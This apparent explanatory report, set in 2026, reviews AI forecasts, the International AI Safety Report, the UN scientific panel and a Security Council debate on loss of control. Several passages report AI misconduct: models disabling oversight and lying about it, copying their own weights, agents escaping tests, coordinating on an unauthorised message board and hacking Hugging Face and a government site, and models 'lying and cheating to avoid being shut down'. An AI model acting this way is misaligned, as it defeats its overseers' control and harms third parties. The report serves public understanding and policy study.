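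Rising demand can preserve jobs even when AI makes each worker much more productive. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to read a scan by 30% (an invented figure). With 10% more radiologists working the same hours, hospitals could read 1.1 / 0.7, or about 1.57, times as many scans. If demand grows to match, all the radiologists keep their jobs.

Elastic demand explains why the jobs survived, but not why radiologists still read scans. Hinton had also predicted that they would stop doing so by about 2021. They still do, with help from about a hundred federally approved AI systems. He says he was "way early" and still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

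In the same interview, Hinton predicted that AI will replace all call-centre workers, because demand for their work is less elastic. The interviewer objected that companies give AI the simple calls and let staff spend longer on the difficult ones, which is the kind of adjustment Hinton had overlooked in radiology.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about what AI can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, although participants had four months to discuss the questions and an incentive to share their best arguments.

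The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%.

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

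| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are closely related, because better language models raised all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would put the chance of all four at about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1, the ratio between the groups' average probabilities. This is modest evidence that the experts better understood how fast AI was improving, and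 very little evidence about whether AI would kill anyone.

The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

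Accuracy on these questions about the next three years had almost no correlation with forecasters' views of long-range risks such as extinction. This is a weak test, since many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, but it undercuts the argument that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust because of their record on short-range questions.

The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which will be a harder test of the forecasts. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

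### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and company leaders, as well as Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and researchers were somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but assuming that what they promised within six months would take six to eighteen would have given quite accurate forecasts.

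Todd was more optimistic than most but still underestimated the pace of progress on several questions. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Forecasts were furthest off on famous open problems in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. An OpenAI model solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, and Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

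In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala were right to use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an event that nobody can date with confidence, because it depends on new insight as well as steady work. The wait was short in this case, although people usually take such uncertainty as a reason to expect a long one.

Todd chose which forecasts to score and was partly defending a March 2025 article that critics had called hype, so the selection may favour examples of fast progress. Todd also reports forecasts that overestimated progress or may prove to have done so, including a median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026.

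Todd thinks part of the problem was treating each percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step. A rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can allow for this by predicting the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score of *p*. Suppose a model scores 2% and its odds double every three months (an invented rate). It will score about 4% after three months, 25% after a year and 84% after two years. A forecaster who extended the first three months in a straight line would expect only 17% after two years.

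Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Most of the respondents with experience in AI were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
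| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted most benchmark results well and overestimated one, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy gave no reason to prefer one long-range forecast over another.

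### Kokotajlo's scenarios

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) went through that scenario with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo was right that companies would spend over $100 million on training runs by 2023 and earn large revenues. He foresaw a conflict between the US and China over chips, but expected it two years later than it happened. He also predicted that models would improve by writing notes to themselves and working in organised groups, much as agents do now, and that AI assistants would take off in 2026. He underestimated how many people would regularly talk to chatbots by then, expecting hundreds of millions, but correctly predicted that AI would not yet have raised GDP growth.

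Kokotajlo wrongly expected the internet to split into separate systems for different political groups. He also expected companies to build new chip factories faster than they did. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda and now thinks he was probably wrong. He isn't certain, because outsiders have little data on how many political posts come from bots or whether those posts persuade anyone.

It was an impressive set of predictions for 2021. However, many were too vague to score, and Kokotajlo helped to grade them himself.

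The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August the project raised this to 70 to 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in scoring, because the second estimate left out older predictions, including one that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score at that point was 74.5%.

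The speed gives a rough way to adjust the scenario's dates:

actual months = months in the scenario / speed

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. If progress runs at 90% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after about 26 months, in late spring 2027, and at 70%, after 33 months, in January 2028.

The predictions varied too much in accuracy for a single speed to describe them all. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion. The scenario also had China merging its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened. In numerical terms, its biggest error was that it greatly overestimated public concern about AI, at least as measured by the poll it used.

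Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But its most important predictions, that AI will automate AI research and then deceive the company that built it, concern 2027 and later. Two years of roughly correct forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores are only weak evidence for those predictions.

### Abilities and effects

Forecasters in recent years have mostly underestimated what AI can do and often overestimated how much it would change jobs, politics and public opinion. Open Philanthropy found that entrants in a cash-prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

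There are exceptions on both sides. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and judged them "just right" overall as of 2023. The underestimates are therefore mostly recent, and may come from an acceleration that few people expected. Forecasters also underestimated revenue and the number of users, which are effects of a kind.

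People took up AI faster than forecasters expected, but its use has changed jobs and institutions less than many forecasters feared or hoped. The bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would produce this result.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. The worst errors, such as Hinton's, came from people who assumed that a job would disappear because AI could do one of its tasks.

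Some of these overestimates for 2026 may prove wrong only about timing, so the same forecasters could still be right about 2046.

### Forecasts decades ahead

Even one-year forecasts often fail. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own since 2018, rating 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But LEAP's median date for AGI, 2050, is almost thirty times as far away as those 300-day events.

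Some subjects are harder to forecast over the long range than others. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

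The experts in the 2022 tournament had some advantage on short-range AI questions, so their longer forecasts may have some value too. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that rarely change, which gave forecasters a better chance. AI is changing quickly, so it is probably harder to forecast than either of those subjects.

Old technology forecasts could provide a larger record, but most are difficult to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives examples from the 1970s and 1980s. One of the clearest, from 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly and demographers had good data, which made this forecast easier. Many other forecasts were too vague to score, or concerned figures nobody collects any more. As a result, there is no reliable success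 rate for old forecasts to apply directly to AI.

Correcting for past bias doesn't work well either, because the direction of the bias has changed. Forecasters expected too much of AI in the 1960s, were about right between 2016 and 2023 on one set of milestones, and have expected too little since. In 2022, someone trying to avoid Simon's overoptimism might have moved their dates later and made their forecasts less accurate. Moving every date earlier now, to correct for the recent underestimates, could also make forecasts less accurate.

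Small errors about the speed of AI progress also matter more in longer-range forecasts. If AI progresses at 70 to 90% of the speed a forecaster expects, and the forecaster is right about everything else, an event forecast for two years from now arrives about 3 to 10 months late. An event forecast for 25 years from now arrives about 3 to 11 years late.

Forecasters rarely admit how uncertain they are. Carlini (2025), an AI security researcher, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about AI's performance in programming contests by 2027, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. Carlini found overconfidence both in people who expected AGI soon and in people who dismissed it.

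AI might eventually make better long-range forecasts than people. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody yet knows how well they do on less conventional ones. Developers can test an AI on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, which they can't do with a person who remembers what happened. Testing 25-year forecasts this way would require a capable model trained only on text from 2001 or earlier, and far less digital text exists from that period.

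If humanity survives to 2100, that will hardly help show whether the superforecasters or the experts were better at forecasting extinction from AI. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the experts gave 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

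## What have official scientific panels told governments?

Two official sources review the evidence on AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report is an annual review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations (UN) body that published its first report in July 2026. Neither has given a probability that people will lose control of AI.

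### How the International AI Safety Report works

World leaders asked for the report at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to produce it and agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a permanent home, the UK government (2025) said when the first edition came out.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of the report, written by a team of more than 30 people. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then read a combined draft. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers have full discretion over the text, so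 no government or company can veto a finding. They discuss how well different safeguards work but make no specific policy recommendations.

The contributors include people on opposite sides of the debate about AI's future. The writing group includes Sayash Kapoor, who expects bottlenecks to slow AI's effects, and Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought. Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton are both senior advisers. A text that has to satisfy such a group is unlikely to back either side's forecast.

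Thirty countries, including the US and China, supported the first edition, according to Idaho Business Review's *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*. The 2026 edition lists China, but not the US, among the countries with nominees on the advisory panel.

### Capabilities to 2030

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly stall, slow down, continue or accelerate by 2030. They use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries:

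| Progress | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Speeds of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Slows | A useful assistant that can correct its errors but can't reliably learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | The doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
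| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, though usually not at physical work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios have no probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues report little agreement among experts about which is most likely. In the first scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. That is very hard to believe after the mathematical results of 2026, even if AI makes no further progress.

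Most of the numbers in this part of the report extend a trend. In 2025, agents could complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubled every seven months, METR's older estimate, they would manage tasks of several days by 2030. The report gives the growth in training compute by 2030 as 125-fold in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, the first over three years (5³ = 125) and the second over five (5⁵ = 3,125).

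The few probabilities come from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts gave an even chance that AI's score on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By July 2026, when the UN panel published its own report, the best score on the benchmark's first three tiers was already 88%.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

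### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escapes a test environment but is shut down the next day would not count. They call gradual disempowerment "passive" loss of control and mostly leave it out, though a chapter on human autonomy partly covers it.

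They say three things would have to come together. AI would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use them to do so, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. How much opportunity it has depends on how important the systems around it are, what it can access, and what it is permitted to do. An agent that runs cloud servers has far more opportunity to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot does.

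The report attributes experts' disagreement to different expectations about these three conditions. Some experts think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think even human extinction is plausible. The report gives no probabilities for the conditions, but differences over each one multiply, as with the steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. To use invented figures, multiplying three chances of 80% gives about 51%, while multiplying three chances of 20% gives 0.8%.

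The evidence on abilities came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. In another test, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These models usually failed at something basic or got caught, and they couldn't carry out long plans on their own. Bengio and colleagues therefore conclude that current AI poses no immediate risk of loss of control, but that the relevant abilities are improving.

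That conclusion rests on evidence from before December 2025. OpenAI's agents have since weakened real monitoring, which had previously been seen only in staged tests. None of the incidents companies disclosed in 2026 seems to have left people unable to regain control, so the main conclusion may still hold, though by a smaller margin.

### Changes since the 2025 edition

The first edition said that experts disagreed partly about timing. Information Age's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report* quotes its mention of the view that the worst risks were "decades away". The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control gives no such timescale and focuses on the conditions that would have to hold for it to happen.

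The contributors also described their disagreements more mildly in 2026, writing that they "differ on some points". In 2025 they had written that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", a passage that Knott highlights in *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of university seminar slides. The change may be only stylistic, since they still disagree substantively about the speed of progress and loss of control.

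Two interim updates came out between the editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in October, said that new training methods had let AI reason step by step and work alone for longer, which made it harder to oversee. Bengio's second update, published in November with 68 co-authors, covered safeguards and risk management. By the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio was saying that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The evidence that models can deceive people and recognise tests had become much stronger, but neither edition used it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

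The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups, serve as individuals, and promise not to take instructions from any government. They elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

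According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's task is to document scientific agreement and disagreement in a way that is useful for policy, without prescribing policy. The panel is not allowed to cover military AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons.

The members wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. It represents their broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point. They plan to consult outside experts more widely now that the report is out, whereas outside experts review the International AI Safety Report before publication.

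The panel comes close to recommending policy in places. Its members write that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists.

### The UN panel's long-range findings

The panel divides the future into short, medium and long term but gives no dates for them. In the short term it expects larger models and early agents that do real work. In the medium term it expects networks of agents, AI that reasons about causes, and AI combined with robotics. Its long-term list includes agents that improve themselves, an exponential acceleration of the technology, and AI as an established participant in the economy.

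The panel lists one sequence of events, whereas the OECD describes four scenarios. The panel mentions shortages of energy and good data, but it doesn't describe a future in which they stop progress. A government could easily read the list as a prediction that self-improving AI will arrive, although the panel gives no date or probability for it.

The panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI "grows significantly" as people give it more freedom to act. Existing oversight can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions, and developers have no dependable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The panel adds that AI is speeding up its own development, which makes loss of control more likely because people may end up trying to control systems that can outsmart them.

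The report's long-range economic forecasts vary widely. One estimate is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops towards zero. Most of the other benefits in the report are already happening. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and this prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat those who needed it.

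The panel gives much more space to present harms and inequality than to the distant future. Three of its eight main findings concern who builds AI and which countries and languages it leaves behind. The US has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions about governing AI. Two more findings cover false information and human rights. The panel discusses loss of control mainly in one finding, about AI agents.

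One example comes from Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides" in the sentence "You have been given intravenous antibiotics." This emphasis is reasonable because the panel answers to all UN member states, most of which use AI built in other countries. But it leaves those states with little help in judging the forecasts of catastrophe.

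### How people received the UN report

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", and they discussed the UN report on AI in Geneva a few days later. The Holy See had already called for a "rigorous assessment" of AI's opportunities and risks, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI* (2026). News coverage such as The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* covered both the benefits and the risks.

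Scholars have paid more attention to the panel's role than to its forecasts. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the report as a preliminary framework that gives countries common evidence to argue from. Three weeks before the report came out, Tony Oweke, a researcher who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities and scientists need freedom from political influence. He warns that bodies like this lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

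### How likely, and how far ahead?

The UN panel and Bengio and colleagues both treat loss of control as a serious possibility and decline to say how likely it is. The UN panel sounds more worried, even where the evidence is similar. It cites models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down", and gives less emphasis than Bengio and colleagues do to how often such attempts failed.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report broadly agree, but this is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be. Bengio leads both groups, at least two other people (Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir) worked on both reports, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report as a source.

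Bengio and colleagues look ahead to 2030 and write that later progress is even harder to forecast. The UN panel looks further ahead but gives no dates. As a result, neither examines the 2040s and 2050s in detail, although the typical AI researcher or LEAP expert expects human-level AI in those decades.

Bengio and colleagues quote survey forecasts for a mathematics benchmark and for AI's share of US electricity, but give no probability for loss of control, although AI Impacts had already asked thousands of researchers about it. Those answers are rough, so a scientific panel has good reason to handle them carefully. Still, the omission is important because "some experts" could mean one expert in twenty or one in two, and a government would probably want to know which.

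### Criticisms and replies

A panel that needs consensus may be too cautious. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Ressa told reporters the UN panel had deliberately required broad scientific agreement before including a finding, and defended the result as the best evidence available at the time. This requirement protects the report's credibility, but it also excludes warnings that only a minority of scientists accept, and that minority could be right about a danger that has not yet appeared.

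Bengio used stronger language in the press release than the panel did in its report. The panel writes that science can't guarantee that agents will follow instructions. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio said science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause "catastrophic harm". His statement is true, but it would be true whether the risk were one in a million or one in two.

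People who find loss of control implausible could instead complain that the reports are too alarming. Bengio and colleagues answer that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely or severe, or that governments must act on it. Bengio also told Transformer that "we can't be in total denial" now that experiments have produced some evidence. That evidence is a good reason to study deception in AI, but it gives weaker support to the most extreme scenarios, which still depend on abilities that nobody has observed.

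*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first edition for concentrating on technical fixes and argues that a reliable AI is not necessarily a safe one. The 2026 edition partly meets this objection by treating the setting in which people use an AI as one of the conditions for loss of control and including a chapter on how societies can withstand AI failures.

The hardest complaint to answer is that the reports are too slow, and their authors largely accept it. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave it as their reason for publishing interim updates. Even so, the February 2026 edition put AI's 50% time horizon at 2.5 hours, about half of what METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 two months earlier. By November, METR's highest figure for public models was more than ten times the report's.

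The UN panel plans short briefs on urgent subjects, and its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* web page. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow almost sevenfold in the ten months between the first report and the next.

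## How have governments and diplomats responded?

Governments have had to respond to the scientific panels' warnings without a probability, because neither panel gave one. By late 2026 many governments had publicly accepted that people could lose control of AI, but they had agreed on very little that would make a company or a state act differently. The United States, whose companies build the most capable models, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

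### Three early texts

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and listed problems of control among the possible causes. The declaration gives no dates or probabilities, and its only forecast is that AI will keep changing quickly and unpredictably. This vagueness probably made it easier to sign, because a government could endorse it without believing that AGI was close. British officials had likewise prepared five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints, without choosing between them.

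The 2025 report *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* used a much more specific forecast, that AGI could arrive within the decade. A panel chaired by the futurist Jerome Glenn, with Bengio among its members, submitted it to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel proposed a special session of the General Assembly, an observatory to watch for AGI, a certification scheme, a framework convention and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

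The date matters to the panel's case because countries often take many years to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force. A treaty needed by 2030 was therefore already late in 2025. If AGI arrives around 2050, as the median expert on LEAP expects, governments have time to learn more first. The former presidents can only advise the Assembly, so it did not have to act on the report.

In September 2025 Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. More than 200 public figures, including Hinton, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce those limits. They relied on the forecast that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that people would find it harder to control "in the coming years". But some red lines hardly depend on a forecast. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, would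 have little downside even if AI stopped improving.

### The summer of 2026

In June 2026 a US government directive suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The models already existed, so the government did not need a long-range forecast to issue it. The directive did not address how fast anyone could build new models.

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the scientific panel. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the Dialogue's launch event in New York. Its first full meeting followed in Geneva in July. The Dialogue gives all member states a place to discuss AI, but it can't make rules, and its remit excludes military uses.

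Much of the pressure on governments that autumn came from inside the AI companies. In July more than 1,100 of their employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned and issued a public warning on 8 September. That month Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

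Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate "armies" of agents to do terrible things across the internet. On 14 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to states and AI developers that the world was on the brink of an irreversible change. On the same day President Trump called such warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

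Chinese officials had different concerns. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for tighter control of AI to protect political stability and defend against cyberattacks. Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained that "threat narratives" made cooperation harder. Guo was responding to Western AI leaders, including Amodei, who wanted Washington to restrict sales of powerful chips to China. Chinese officials could easily see a call to slow AI development as a plan to keep China behind when it comes with a call to restrict chip sales.

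### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial meeting on AI. The Council had discussed AI in each of the previous three years, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this meeting as the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

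The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but its job is to deal with threats to international peace and security. France argued that AI falls within that job because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. An unnamed European diplomat gave a different reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, saying that algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war.

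Recent incidents made the meeting more urgent. The UN panel had just published a brief on the OpenAI agents that escaped their tests in July. According to the brief, the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on the day of the meeting that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics site in June.

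Four outside speakers briefed the Council. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Bengio told members that the dangers were "real and imminent" and named three: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he called for governments to license frontier AI.

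Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that people can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also asked for common ways to measure what AI can do and for fast reporting of incidents. The UN panel had found that developers have no dependable way to control highly autonomous systems, so Altman's standard would be very demanding if a sceptical outsider judged the evidence, though much less so if each company judged its own.

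Amodei, speaking by video, told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists the proposals: narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; tests that keep up with the technology; and common global testing standards. A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, so a ban on using AI to make them would add little law by itself. Testing and verification would add more, because the treaty has no inspection system.

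Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, accepted the need for more transparency but objected to the tone. He thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and criticised "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery. His view carried some weight because his company was the victim of the best-known AI attack of the year. But Hugging Face depends on developers being able to publish models openly, so Delangue has a commercial interest in the outcome, as Altman and Amodei do.

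### How states replied

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the warning most plainly, telling the UN Security Council that the technology's founders fear its ability to do harm and that "they are right" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He called for rigorous testing, government access to what companies are doing, and stronger defences against incidents. A year earlier, Britain's David Lammy had also told the Council that "super-powerful AI" was coming, but presented resilience as the only way forward (United Nations, *10005th Meeting (PM)*).

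France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI's abilities must not grow faster than people's capacity to understand and control them, and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), summarises the speech.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected that approach. He said fast progress was no reason to pause or to create "new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He also called the US the leader in "frontier superintelligence". Trump had made "superintelligence" the government's official word for AI the day before, according to RMF24's Polish news report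 *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, so Kratsios was not announcing that superintelligence exists.

Trump had argued against the forecasts themselves at the General Assembly, saying that people who once claimed global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now saying the same about AI. The "12 years" seems to come from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel on how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. That report did not predict that everyone would die, and Hinton and Bengio are not known for climate forecasts. A better version of the argument would cite failed forecasts about AI, though the recent ones have mostly underestimated its progress.

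China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported human control and stronger regulation but gave development as much weight as security. He said people must always make the final decision in military uses, and accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". A longer Xinhua account on the Chinese news site 东南网, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), adds that Fu wanted every country to be free to choose its AI products and the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

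Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, doubted that the Council should discuss the subject. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports his speech in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Repkin argued that Western states dominate the Council and that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. He preferred specialised forums, such as the group in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons, and called it counterproductive to look at AI only as a source of risk. He said each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons, for example by limiting a weapon's types of target, where it operates or for how long.

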